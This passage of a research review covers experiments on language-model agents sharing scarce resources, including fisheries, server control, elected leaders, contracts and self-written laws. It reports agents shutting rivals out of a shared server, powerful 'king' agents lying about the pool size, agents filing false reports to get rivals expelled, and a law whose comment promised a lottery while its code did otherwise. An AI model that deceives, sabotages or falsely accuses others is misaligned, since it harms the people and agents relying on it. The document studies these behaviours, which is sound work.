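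More computing power would not have resolved the conflict, because the three agents' instructions couldn't all be carried out on the same program. Giving all three the same target language would have removed it without adding any resources. Counting control of the server as the scarce resource would make every pair of incompatible goals a case of scarcity, including those that a larger supply would not relieve. The experiment is good evidence that agents will sabotage each other when their instructions clash, but it doesn't show what they do when a resource runs low.

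### Newer models

The server experiment also shows how quickly results can become outdated. Anthropic ran it 120 times with each model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in most runs one agent shut the others out or the agents never reached a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, though some truces came only after an agent had locked the others out and then let them back in.

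Stronger models may not behave better under scarcity. In the commerce study, the researchers ranked 12 models by the profit they made when running a vending business alone. The ranking had almost no correlation (−0.07) with how often a model sent misaligned emails. Stronger models also weren't more likely to target weaker ones.

Searches of recent preprints found no experiment that varied the scarcity of a shared resource for the strongest models of late 2026. The newest such experiment found was Rehm's, from September 2026, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Choudhury and colleagues tested a newer model a month later, but they limited one agent's turns rather than a shared resource. How the best current agents share a resource that is running out is therefore an open question.

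### A decisive experiment

A better experiment would vary regrowth, survival need and instructions separately. Five agents could share a pool of at most 100 credits while working on programming tasks, with each agent using 7 credits a round at full speed. The credits would pay for the agents' actual use of their models, so an agent without credits couldn't work. This would give each agent the kind of stake that Downes and colleagues ask for. Credits left in the pool would multiply before the next round, up to the cap.

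| What varies | Levels |
|---|---|
| Regrowth per round | × 2, × 1.54 or × 1.39, for sustainable yields of 50, 35 and 28 credits |
| Credits an agent needs per round to stay in the game | None, 5 or 7 |
| Instruction | Finish your tasks; the same, plus stay running at all costs; the same, plus keep the pool usable for everyone |

These levels make 27 combinations. Full-speed demand is always 35 credits, so the demand-to-yield ratio is 0.7, 1 or 1.25. A survival need of 5 credits per agent totals 25, which even the slowest pool can supply. A need of 7 totals 35, which the slowest pool can't supply for long. Shortage is unavoidable only in that combination of regrowth and need. The instruction to stay running also appears in conditions where nothing can remove an agent, which separates the effect of survival language from the effect of a real threat.

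Agents should know the regrowth rate from the start, and every run should begin with a full pool. In every condition, agents should also be able to misreport their use, take credits reserved for a colleague or charge an outsider's account. Otherwise, a difference in theft or deception between conditions might only reflect what the rules allowed.

Each group then needs a comparison with agents that don't react to scarcity. In the simplest baseline, the agents take a total of 35 credits every round. At the two faster regrowth rates, the pool can supply this indefinitely. At the slowest, the stock falls from 100 credits to 90, 77, 58 and 32, then runs out in the fifth round. If a group's pool lasts longer than that at the slowest rate, the agents have held back. Taking 50 credits a round would empty it in the third round, two rounds sooner because of the agents' behaviour.

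Some models won't take exactly 35 credits even when the pool regrows fast. A second baseline would therefore take the requests that the same model made under fast regrowth and replay them in the slower pools. The full change in the outcome splits into two parts:

change due to scarcity = (replay in the slow pool − real group in the fast pool) + (real group in the slow pool − replay in the slow pool).

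The first bracket is the mechanical effect and the second is the behavioural effect. Suppose the pool lasts 12 rounds with fast regrowth, five in the replay and four with the real group. Scarcity has then shortened its life by eight rounds, seven through the mechanical effect and one through the behavioural effect.

With 20 runs of each combination, the experiment would take 540 runs per model. That would give the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between two regrowth rates overall. Between two single combinations, the difference would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. The models should include the strongest available and one from an earlier study, such as GPT-5.4-mini, so that the results can be compared with that study's. Further runs could mix models from different developers and vary whether agents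 are told that they are in a test.

The explanations predict different results. If scarcity by itself makes agents exploitative, they should take more than in the replay as regrowth slows, even when they have no survival need and receive the plainest instruction. If the danger of dropping out makes them exploitative, the excess should appear mainly where a fair share is too small to live on. If survival language is responsible, agents told to stay running at all costs should take more even when nothing can stop them running. If moderate scarcity encourages restraint, groups should fall furthest below the replay at a ratio of 1. If agents carry on as before, their requests should match the replay at every regrowth rate, and the pool should collapse only where it regrows too slowly to replace what they take.

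## Which rules and norms restore restraint

Most of the agents described so far could do little except complain when another agent took too much. Communities that sustain real fisheries and pastures for generations usually have stronger tools for limiting overuse, and researchers have started testing some of these tools with language model agents. Very few of these tests vary how scarce the resource is, so a rule that works in them may still fail in a shortage.

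Elinor Ostrom's eight design principles describe what the successful communities had in common. As Zhou and Ianchenko summarise them, the resource has clear boundaries, and it is clear who may use it. The rules fit local conditions, and the people who live under the rules set them. Somebody monitors both the users and the resource. Worse offences bring heavier penalties, and members have an accessible way to settle disputes. Outside authorities recognise the users' right to organise. If the resource belongs to a larger system, several layers of organisation govern it.

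Laboratory experiments help explain why such arrangements work. In 1992, Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner reported on groups of eight people who repeatedly chose how much to invest in a common pool, whose return fell if they invested too much. Groups that could neither talk nor punish earned 21 percent of the most they could have made from the pool. When members could pay a fee to fine each other, earnings rose to 37 percent, but subtracting the fees and fines left only 9 percent. A single discussion raised earnings to 55 percent, and repeated discussions raised them to 73 percent. Groups that talked once and then chose to adopt a system of fines did best, earning 93 percent, or 90 percent after fees and fines, because hardly anybody broke the agreement.

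Fines without discussion left people worse off than no rules, while fines that backed up an agreement cost very little. People in this experiment had the same opportunities to use the pool in every round, however much they had used it before, so the results don't show whether agreements survive when a resource runs low.

### Talking

The monthly meeting is the closest thing to an institution in GovSim. Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four models that had sustained a resource in more than a tenth of their runs (GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen-110B). Talking reduced overuse by 21 percent according to the paper's introduction, or 22 percent according to its results. These figures probably understate the benefit, because the overuse score does not count cases where each member of a group takes slightly too much.

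In most meetings, the agents agreed on a limit at or below what the resource could replenish. When a language model sorted their remarks by type, 54 percent were negotiation and 45 percent were sharing information or proposing solutions. The remaining 1 percent included both excuses and punishment. Talking seems to have helped because the agents settled on a shared limit. Agents that had taken too much usually avoided discussing it.

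Most of the weaker models emptied the lake before the first meeting, so meetings could not help them. Piatti and colleagues also didn't repeat the comparison with a scarcer resource. If the stock were shrinking, agents would have to renegotiate the limit as it fell, and a group that kept to last month's limit could collapse even if its discussions stayed polite.

### Voting on a norm

Gupta and colleagues replaced open discussion with a vote. At the end of each round, every agent proposes a short norm in ordinary language and votes on the proposals. The program announces the winner before the next round. Agents also see how well a few others have done and can imitate them. Each agent starts with a personal norm that is either altruistic, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or selfish, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant".

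The researchers tested three models with voting, imitation or both removed, in runs of up to 50 rounds. Groups lasted an average of 16.2 rounds with neither, 17.6 with only imitation and 27.1 with only voting. The published averages imply about 23 rounds for groups with both, so adding imitation to voting seems to have shortened the runs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may copy short-term winners, and in a fishery the short-term winner is often whoever caught the most.

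Voting alone didn't help every model. GPT-4o's groups lasted only 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B.

This is one of the few studies of norms to compare a scarce resource with a plentiful one, although these averages combine the two. The researchers ran seven models in a harsh lake, where fish regrew slowly, and in a rich one. A run ended as soon as one villager starved, even if plenty of fish remained. In the harsh lake, groups of larger models lasted longer if they started out altruistic. In the rich lake, groups of smaller models often did better if they started out selfish, because some altruistic groups caught too little and starved.

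The result for the rich lake is less certain. The choice of model explained 28 percent of the variation in how long groups lasted there, while the starting attitude explained 2 percent. The effect of attitude did not differ significantly between models in the rich lake. It did in the harsh lake, which supports the finding about larger models.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o settled on cautious norms in the rich lake and lasted about 30 rounds regardless of their starting attitude. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its fishing target early and raised it slightly after round 40, and its groups often reached the 50-round cap. A group can therefore starve under a norm that only praises restraint, even when the lake could support more fishing. Ostrom's principle that rules should fit local conditions applies to underfishing as well as overfishing.

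### Paying to punish

In the same simulation, an agent can penalise another for its conduct, at some loss to itself. The evidence that punishment helps comes from simple agents that follow fixed formulas. When Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment after 15 rounds, these agents stopped cooperating sooner and used up the fish faster. Their tests with language models removed voting and imitation but left punishment in place, so they don't show what punishment contributed.

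Among the programmed agents, harsher penalties generally helped groups last longer when the regrowth rate was between 0.25 and 0.75. The harsh lake's rate of 0.2 is just below this range, so punishment may help least where the resource is scarcest.

Punishment also requires someone willing to carry it out. Everyone benefits when somebody punishes a cheat, but only the punisher gives something up to do it, so a selfish agent would rather leave it to others. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose between a community whose members could punish and reward each other and one without sanctions. Most people chose the community without sanctions at first, but nearly everyone eventually moved to the other one.

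*Corrupted by Reasoning* tested whether language models would join and fund such an institution. Borah (2026) reports in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* that the reasoning models opted out of costly punishment and contributed less to the common pot, leaving both themselves and their groups worse off. This fits o1-mini's plan to free-ride on the others' contributions, since an agent that won't contribute to the pot has even less reason to fund punishment. The game had no stock that could run down, so scarcity played no part in the result.

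### Reporting and removal

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* removes the burden of punishing others from the agents, who only file reports, while a program removes offenders for the rest of the run. The study covers social media marketing, competing chatbots and a fishery, and in each case half of the agents follow the norms and half don't. The researchers produced the non-compliant agents either by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to fishing or marketing, or by prompting it to win at all costs.

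In the simplest version, a single report removes an agent. Non-compliant agents exploited this by falsely accusing their competitors. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the specially trained agents got compliant agents removed almost as fast as compliant agents got them removed. In the fishery, these agents' reports were mostly accurate. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* attributes the difference to self-interest, because an agent that wants fish gains from removing whoever catches the most. But agents that had only been told to win aggressively filed so many false reports that most of the fishery's agents were gone within three rounds.

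The researchers then tried four safeguards. The simplest has a small language model check every report. A stricter version also removes anyone whose report fails the check. The other two keep a reputation score for each agent, so that reports from unreliable agents count for less. An agent with v valid reports and f false ones has a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f),

which starts at 2/3. The program checks an accused agent once the reputations of its accusers add up to 2/3. After one false report, an agent's reputation falls to 1/2, so it can no longer trigger a check alone.

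Under this formula, an agent can still maintain its reputation while mixing false reports with true ones. The escalating version prevents this by replacing f with k × (1 + 2 + … + f), so that each false report adds a larger penalty than the last. If k is 3, one false report lowers a new agent's reputation from 0.67 to 0.33, and a second lowers it to 0.17.

The table shows how well each rule separated the two kinds of agent in the fishery. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random.

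| Rule | Trained on bad advice or insecure code | Told to win at all costs | Given hints about abusing reports | Told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report removes an agent | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Check every report | 3.76 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| Reputation | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Reputation with escalating penalties | 4.47 | 1.91 | 1.77 | 2.23 |

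Removing false reporters works best when abuse is blatant. In other settings it also removes honest agents that make a mistake. Among the chatbots with specially trained offenders, it scored 0.72, worse than random removal. Escalating penalties ranked first or second in 11 of the study's 12 combinations of setting and offender, so they are the safer choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of offender to expect.

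These scores measure who was removed, not how many fish were left. Even removing the wrong agents can protect a stock, as it did in Perolat and colleagues' experiment.

Regrowth was the same in every run, but a shortage might make false reports more tempting. Rehm's smallest lake can feed only four of its five agents, so any four would have a reason to get the fifth removed, even if it had broken no rule.

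### Choosing a leader

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added leaders to GovSim. A leader proposes a non-binding fishing policy and reports to the group before the discussion. Only the leader sees every agent's true catch. In some groups, the same agent leads throughout. In others, four candidates write competing policies each round and the remaining agents vote.

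The prompts give leaders and candidates different attitudes. Competitive leaders aim to do better than the others, individualistic ones aim to get the most for themselves, prosocial ones aim for the group to do well, and altruistic ones will sacrifice their own catch for the group. The table shows results from runs of at most six rounds, each with eight GPT-4o agents that the researchers had told to be truthful.

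| Leadership | Rounds survived | Runs lasting all six rounds (%) | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 0 | 118 |
| Permanent, competitive | 1.1 | 0 | 101 |
| Permanent, individualistic | 3.2 | 40 | 165 |
| Permanent, altruistic | 5.2 | 80 | 182 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 5.8 | 90 | 221 |
| Elected, average of three mixes of candidates | 4.5 | 63 | 179 |

Across all their models, Faulkner and colleagues report that groups with elections caught 55.4 percent more fish than groups without leaders and lasted 128.6 percent longer. They also caught 16.7 percent more than groups with permanent leaders, but the average for permanent leaders includes competitive ones, who ruined the lake almost immediately. Groups with a permanent prosocial leader did better than the elected average on every measure in the paper's table. Elections seem to help mainly by keeping competitive leaders out, since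 competitive candidates often received no votes.

The comparison with leaderless groups doesn't isolate the effect of elections, because the candidates also fish. They make up half of the fishermen in a group with elections, and each has a special attitude. In one of the three mixes, most of them are altruistic or prosocial. Some of the extra fish may have survived because these candidates caught less, whoever won. A fairer test would keep the same four candidates and compare electing a leader with choosing one by lot.

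Groups whose candidates leaned towards selfishness also lasted less time when the prompts allowed agents to deceive, at 1.8 rounds instead of 3.9. Faulkner and colleagues multiplied the remaining fish by a random number between 1 and 3 each round, which on average matches the doubling in GovSim. This made regrowth unpredictable without making fish scarcer overall, so the study doesn't show whether voters would still prefer a cautious candidate under scarcity.

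### An agent with more power than the rest

Borah's simulation, SovSim, examines what happens when one agent has more power and nobody can vote it out. Four agents share a pool that starts at $120. After each of 12 rounds, whatever is left doubles, up to $120. In the equal version, all four choose at once and can take up to $30 each. In the boss version, one agent chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but still has the $30 limit. In the king version, the agent who chooses last can take everything that remains. In the fourth version, the king also tells the others how large the pool is before they choose, and may lie.

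Across the six models in Borah's main results, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in 90 percent of runs among equals. The share fell to 47 percent with a boss, 23 percent with a king and 13 percent with a king who could lie. A boss was not allowed to take more than anyone else, so choosing last with full information was enough to do considerable damage. Kings that could lie gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated the pool, which encouraged the others to take less and left more for the king.

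The role names don't explain the effect. Borah repeated the king version for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with labels such as "Agent D" in place of "king", and the results barely changed.

Across eleven models, Borah reports a correlation of −0.86 between how much of the remaining pool the powerful agent (the "king") took per round and how long the pool lasted. Part of this correlation comes from how the extraction rate is measured. A king that empties the pool in the first round averages 100 percent because there are no later rounds to lower the average, while one that takes nothing for 11 rounds and everything in the last averages about 8 percent. The weaker agents (the "peasants") also contributed to the depletion. With o4-mini, every peasant took more than a sustainable share in every round of the king version.

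Taking everything early hurt the kings too, so selfishness alone can't explain their behaviour. Each dollar an agent takes is worth a third of a point to that agent, while each dollar left in the pool is worth a quarter of a point to each of the four agents. If the others leave $75, a king scores 25 points that round by taking it all and 18.75 by taking nothing. Taking it all therefore gains the king 6.25 points but gives up whatever it could have earned in later rounds. GPT-4o-mini's kings took nearly everything immediately, and the group's total score was 42, compared with 1,032 among equals. Yet when Borah asked the six models, outside the game, whether a quick grab or a sustainable plan would earn more, each answered at least 92 percent of the questions correctly.

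The design comes from a single-round experiment that James Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people. Human kings took $18.16 on average. In the first round of SovSim, GPT-4o's kings took about the same, $17.40, while Llama 3.3 70B's took $60 and GPT-4o-mini's $72.60. In another version of the human experiment, the payoffs were equivalent but the money began as private property that people contributed to a fund, and kings took only 63 cents. This suggests that describing a resource as common property can loosen restraint by itself. SovSim doesn't vary the size of the pool or its regrowth, and its agents can't talk to each other or punish the king.

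### Contracts, mediators and reputations

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, played four short games in every combination and were told to maximise their own points. In one game, a prisoner's dilemma, each player scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player scores 3 and the other scores 0. The table gives the average score across the four games, on a scale where universal defection is 0 and universal cooperation is 100.

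| Arrangement | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agents play once | 7 |
| Reputation, detailed | Partners change, and agents see a partner's record and the records of its past partners | 23 |
| Reputation, simple | Partners change, and agents see only a partner's own record | 32 |
| Repetition | The same agents keep playing each other | 59 |
| Mediation | Agents may hand their choice to a mediator whose plan is public | 70 |
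| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80 |

A contract changes the payoff of each choice. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects must give the other 2 points. A lone defector now ends up with 1 point instead of 3, and its victim with 2 instead of 0. Each player now scores higher by cooperating, whatever the other does. A mediator can achieve the same by promising to cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate their choice to it, and to defect on behalf of any player who delegates alone.

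Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish players could sustain cooperation under all of these arrangements, given detailed records in the case of reputation and a high enough chance of further rounds. But the models did far better under some arrangements than others, and reputation became less effective when they had more information about past partners. The theory also allows everyone to keep defecting, so it can show that an arrangement could work but not that it will work with a given model.

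The researchers then simulated a population that gradually shifts towards the models with the highest scores. The average score fell from 7 to 2 without any arrangement, but rose to at least 99 with repetition, mediation or contracts. Willis and colleagues found that users who copy successful assistants drive a population towards selfishness. The simulation results suggest that the same pressure can favour cooperation when the rules make cooperating profitable.

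Contracts also allowed exploitation. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o scored 45. An agreement can raise the total score and still favour the agents that are better at drafting or choosing agreements.

These games have no resource that can run out. A contract for a lake would have to cover fish that nobody has caught yet, and somebody would have to collect the payments, which a starving agent may be unable to make.

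### How large a fine would have to be

A fine on the GovSim lake works much like such a contract. Suppose four fishermen take 10 tonnes each from the full lake and Luke considers taking the remaining 60 instead of his 10. The group detects a grab with probability p and fines the culprit F tonnes. If Luke cares only about this month, he gains 50 tonnes by cheating and expects to lose pF. The fine removes the gain if

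F ≥ 50/p.

Certain detection therefore requires a fine of 50 tonnes, and a one-in-four chance requires 200.

If Luke also values later months, the fine only has to cover the difference between the grab and the 10/(1 − d) tonnes that restraint is worth to him at a discount factor of d:

F ≥ [60 − 10/(1 − d)]/p.

The table gives the smallest sufficient fine in tonnes.

| Discount factor | Certain detection | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 10 |
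|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only this month counts) | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 53 | 107 | 267 |
| 5/6 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The group cannot collect many of these fines. If Luke has no savings, it can take at most the 60 tonnes he has just caught. If he cares only about this month, that maximum fine deters him only when the chance of detection is at least 83 percent. If his discount factor is 0.7, a 44 percent chance is enough. GovSim's public record of catches already makes detection certain.

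Slower regrowth requires heavier fines. If Luke's discount factor is 0.7 and detection is certain, the necessary fine rises from 27 tonnes to 51 when the fish multiply by 1.5 instead of 2. If the fish still multiply by 2 but the lake shrinks to 56 tonnes, the fine falls from 27 tonnes to 15, in proportion to the catch. This holds only while a fair share is enough to live on, because a fisherman who expects to starve next month loses little if a fine makes him starve this month.

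Deterring smaller offences takes a fine even when the fisherman is patient. If John takes 20 tonnes instead of 10 and the others repair the damage, he gains 6.4 tonnes at a discount factor of 0.9. With a one-in-two chance of detection, a fine of 12.8 tonnes would be enough. If the group instead threatened to ban him permanently, even a 7 percent chance of detection would remove the gain. But a ban is harsh for one large catch, and it would punish an honest mistake just as severely.

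The calculation assumes that Luke knows about the fine and weighs it up, which language model agents may not do. Steven Johnson (2026) points out in *Deliberative Curation* that many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent that has been punished may not know it the next time it acts. An agent also loses little when its identity is banned. He therefore recommends penalties that the system enforces directly, such as blocking access, rather than relying on agents to learn from punishment. On the lake, a cap of 10 tonnes built into the program would work even on a fisherman with no memory, but a fine would work only if the prompt mentioned it each month.

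Agents may also respond to wording alone. Mohammadi and Yavari's guilt messages took nothing away from agents but greatly reduced their use of the forbidden grid. A fine might likewise reduce overfishing simply because the prompt describes it as an offence. Researchers could test this by comparing a fine of 1 tonne with one of 50 tonnes. If both reduced overfishing equally, the agents would be responding to the rule rather than the size of the fine.

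### Ostrom's principles that remain untested

Studies have at least partly tested several of Ostrom's principles on language model agents. Agents have a say in the rules through votes in Gupta and colleagues' study, elections in Faulkner and colleagues' study, and laws they write themselves in Rehm's. The reporting study covers monitoring of users. SovSim shows what can happen when kings lie and users have no reliable information about the resource, although the king's power to take everything was the greater problem.

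No study has properly tested graduated sanctions in a commons. In the reporting study, penalties escalate for false reports, but overfishing always leads to removal. Steven Johnson designed graduated sanctions and a limit on repeated disputes for agents that curate a shared body of knowledge, but his simulation of 100 agents never used either. A direct test would punish overfishing in one group of fishermen with a warning, then a small fine, then a ban, and in another group with an immediate ban. Gentle first penalties should matter most for agents that miscalculate, since a fisherman who takes 20 tonnes by mistake may need only a warning.

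None of these studies has tested ways to resolve disputes over a shared resource, either. The agents in the reporting study can accuse each other, but the accused have no way to appeal. This could matter in a shortage, when an agent may have a good reason to exceed its share. Piatti and colleagues suggest testing whether a group would make an exception for a member that faces serious harm while still preventing abuse.

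Nearly all of these simulations have clear boundaries but don't test their effect, because the researchers fix the membership. When Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer, the existing group had no power to refuse it. Researchers could let the group vote on admission, both when there is enough fish for everyone and when there isn't. Gupta and colleagues, who used a rich lake and a harsh one, come closest to testing whether rules fit local conditions, but the agents in both lakes wrote their own norms. A direct test would impose the norm that worked in the rich lake on the harsh one.

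The right to organise and layered governance are the furthest from being tested, because each simulation has a single group and no higher authority. Testing the right to organise would require an outside operator that could overrule the group's decisions in some runs and had to respect them in others. Layered governance could be tested with several villages that share one river, each with its own rules, under a council that divides the water between them. A village could then exhaust the river even if all its members followed the village's rules.

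## Whether self-government works when there is not enough for everyone

A cap or a fine can stop agents from wasting fish, but it can't feed five agents from a lake that yields enough for four. Either the group must shrink or it must get more food. Rehm's September 2026 study left that decision to the agents. In its simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, they write their own laws, vote on them and live under the ones that pass.

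Each round starts with fishing. The agents then discuss the lake, and each may propose one law, written as a short Python program. A law can cap catches, penalise agents that exceed a cap, move fish between agents' savings and a common treasury, or expel a member. A checker runs every proposal on a copy of the game. If the program breaks a rule, for instance by creating fish from nothing, its author gets an error message and up to two chances to repair it.

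The agents then vote. Their ballots show a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of what it would change immediately, such as "Kate: REMOVED from the game", but not the program itself. A law that wins a majority runs again every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

The three lakes are the ones introduced earlier. One has a capacity that stays at 100 tonnes, while the capacity of the other two shrinks by up to 15 tonnes a round, to 65 and 56. Each agent again needs 7 tonnes a round. Rehm ran eight models, most small or mid-sized, five times each in every condition, for a total of 40 runs per condition. A run counts as a success if it lasts all twelve rounds and no agent starves, even if the group expelled some members.

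### One success in forty

| Lake and arrangement | Successes (%) | Lasted twelve rounds with anyone left (%) | Average members left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes, no laws | 52.5 | 72.5 | 3.12 |
| 100 tonnes, laws | 75.0 | 85.0 | 3.98 |
| 65 tonnes, no laws | 5.0 | 20.0 | 0.53 |
| 65 tonnes, laws | 5.0 | 22.5 | 0.62 |
| 56 tonnes, no laws | 0.0 | 20.0 | 0.45 |
| 56 tonnes, laws | 2.5 | 25.0 | 0.45 |
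| 56 tonnes, laws and extended reasoning | 27.5 | 37.5 | 0.82 |
| 56 tonnes, laws made by a single ruler | 15.0 | 27.5 | 0.47 |
| 56 tonnes, laws and a treasury of 100 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 1.40 |

The last column counts zero for runs that ended early.

In the ample lake, the number of successes rose from 21 without law-making to 30 with it. The difference is significant before correction for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.035) but not after (p = 0.21). Four of the nine extra successes came from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose groups fished the lake out within a few rounds when they had no laws. With laws, four of its five groups succeeded. Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes to one with laws. Mistral Large 3 never succeeded in this lake, with or without laws, because most of its agents caught too little and starved even though there were fish to spare.

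Laws kept groups going about a round longer in the 65-tonne lake but produced no more successes there, and they produced one success in the 56-tonne lake. With so few runs, the study can't rule out a modest benefit. An arrangement with a true success rate of 10 percent would yield at most one success in 40 independent runs about 8 percent of the time.

The shortage alone doesn't explain results this bad. A lake of 56 tonnes can feed four agents indefinitely, yet three quarters of the law-making groups had no members left at the end. The early rounds also provide a surplus. An ideal plan would catch only what the lake can replace, save everything above 7 tonnes per agent while the lake is large, and use those savings to supplement later catches. By the stock equation, the savings would cover the gap through the ninth round. The group could then overfish to feed all five agents for two more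 rounds, but it would be 11 tonnes short in the twelfth. The law-making groups lasted 8.1 rounds on average.

Rehm then changed one thing at a time in the 56-tonne lake. With extended reasoning, eleven runs succeeded, and all of them involved expelling members. Extended reasoning also made agents more willing to pass laws of all kinds, raising the share of proposals that passed from 24 to 62 percent. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups, which had proposed no expulsions without it, proposed five, passed them all and succeeded in three runs out of five. But Qwen 3.5 Flash's groups collapsed after an average of 2.8 rounds, compared with 10.4 when they reasoned less.

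Under a single ruler, one agent's laws took effect without a vote, and the checker stopped the ruler from expelling itself. All six successful expulsions came from two models, Qwen 3.5 122B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three other models, no ruler proposed an expulsion, so there was nothing for a vote to block. Rulers made 3.3 laws per run, compared with 3.7 for voting groups and 10.6 for voting groups with extended reasoning, so it is hard to isolate the effect of concentrated power.

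These results come from one fishery and from groups of five copies of the same model. Five runs per model are too few to rank the models. Stronger models may make better rules.

### Laws that failed at the vote

The agents thought of expulsion often enough. Across the three lakes, they made 2,171 valid proposals under ordinary voting.

| Type of law | Share of proposals (%) | Passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
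| Catch caps | 46.6 | 35.4 |
| Welfare, such as transfers to poorer agents | 29.5 | 23.4 |
| Expulsion, ballot names who goes | 16.9 | 1.6 |
| Expulsion, ballot names nobody | 4.5 | 7.1 |

When a law expels members only under a condition that hasn't yet occurred, such as a very low stock in the lake, the ballot names nobody.

Self-protection explains part of this. Nearly all expulsion laws state a criterion rather than names, so an author may not know whom the law would expel until the checker identifies them. In the 56-tonne lake without extended reasoning, authors voted for their own law 66 percent of the time when it would expel only others and 19 percent of the time when it would expel them too. But agents that a law would have spared also rarely supported it, voting yes 18 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for those it would have expelled.

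Some of these laws deserved to fail because they would have expelled more members than necessary. Of the 118 laws in the 56-tonne lake that named someone, 91 would have expelled at least two members at once, although a healthy lake of that size can feed four. Only one of the 91 passed, and it produced the only success in the table's sixth row.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that law, which applied whenever the stock fell below 28 tonnes. It set the number of agents that could stay by subtracting 14 from the stock, dividing the result by 7 and rounding down, with a minimum of one. Any stock below 28 gives one, so the law expelled four of the five agents, including its author. It passed by three votes to two, and all three votes in favour came from agents it expelled. A comment in the program described a fair lottery, but the code ranked agents by time in the game. All five had been there from the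 start, so the first agent on the list stayed. With one agent taking 7 tonnes a round, a lake of 27 tonnes would recover to 56 in two rounds, which would be enough for four agents.

### Expulsion now or later

Laws that name nobody may pass more often because of other differences, so Rehm tested two versions of one law, which came from a Mistral Small 4 group. In a crisis, the law caps catches and expels any agent whose last catch and savings total less than 7 tonnes. In one version, the crisis has already begun and the ballot names the agent that will be expelled. In the other, the law applies only once the stock falls to 10 tonnes, and the ballot lists no effects. The eight models approved the immediate version on 8 percent of ballots and the deferred version on 55 percent.

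Two thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the deferred version mentioned the expulsion in their written reasons, so most of them had noticed it. When the ballot showed the full program, approval fell for both versions, to 4 and 35 percent, but the gap remained.

The two versions differ in timing as well as in naming. A follow-up separated them, with the following approval rates.

| When the expulsion happens | Ballot names the agent (%) | Ballot doesn't name the agent (%) |
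|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| In a future crisis | 33.0 | 55.0 |

Timing affected approval more than naming did. Naming the agent at risk lowered approval mainly when that agent was the voter. When the expulsion was in the future, naming the voter cut approval from 54 to 15 percent, while naming another agent cut it from 56 to 51 percent.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) draws on an idea from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock that could explain the effect of naming. The idea is that people who would disagree about a particular outcome can agree on a rule when they don't yet know how it will affect them. The idea doesn't explain why agents were also much more willing to expel a named colleague later than immediately.

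A simpler reason for preferring the deferred law is that it may never expel anyone, so the preference is sensible and need not come from how the law is presented. Of the 31 expulsion laws that groups or rulers enacted after seeing a name, 28 were in runs that then removed a member. Of the 66 laws that named nobody, 24 were in such runs.

Delay can also make an expulsion useless. With 10 tonnes in the lake, even a lone survivor without savings starves a round later, because taking the 7 it needs leaves 3, which double to only 6. In the live runs, all seven groups that first expelled someone in the opening three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until the second half of the game. Healthier groups may have acted earlier, but the arithmetic is also a reason to act while the lake is full.

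### Voting for one's own removal

Rehm also asked models to vote on a law that would expel one named agent, either the voter or a colleague. Each vote was a separate question with no game before or after it. Each ballot described one of the three lakes. The ballot for the smallest lake stated that four agents could survive but five could not. It set the lake's capacity at 56 tonnes from the start, whereas in the live game the capacity shrank from 100 tonnes.

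Agents approved their own removal 4 percent of the time in the ample lake, 8 percent in the middle one and 34 percent in the smallest. The voter and the law were the same each time, so scarcity changed how the agents voted. The rise isn't evidence of exploitation, because an agent's removal would have helped nobody in the ample lake.

A short note at the start of the prompt changed the result far more. In the smallest lake, a note about duty to the community raised agents' approval of their own removal to 91 percent, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. Each note is a short paragraph, though Rehm describes the change as a single sentence of framing. In the communal note, accepting such laws is a virtue and sacrifice "will be rewarded at the end of the game through communal survival". The 91 percent therefore partly measures how well models follow an instruction, and Rehm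 treats it as an upper bound on what framing can do.

An agent may also sacrifice itself to fit a story, without checking whether anyone benefits. In a study by Downes and colleagues, Claude agents let themselves go insolvent to protect a shared resource that existed only in the prompt. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company Emergence AI's account of its own simulation, describes an agent called Mira that cast the deciding vote for its own removal after the group's politics and its relationships broke down, although no shortage required the removal.

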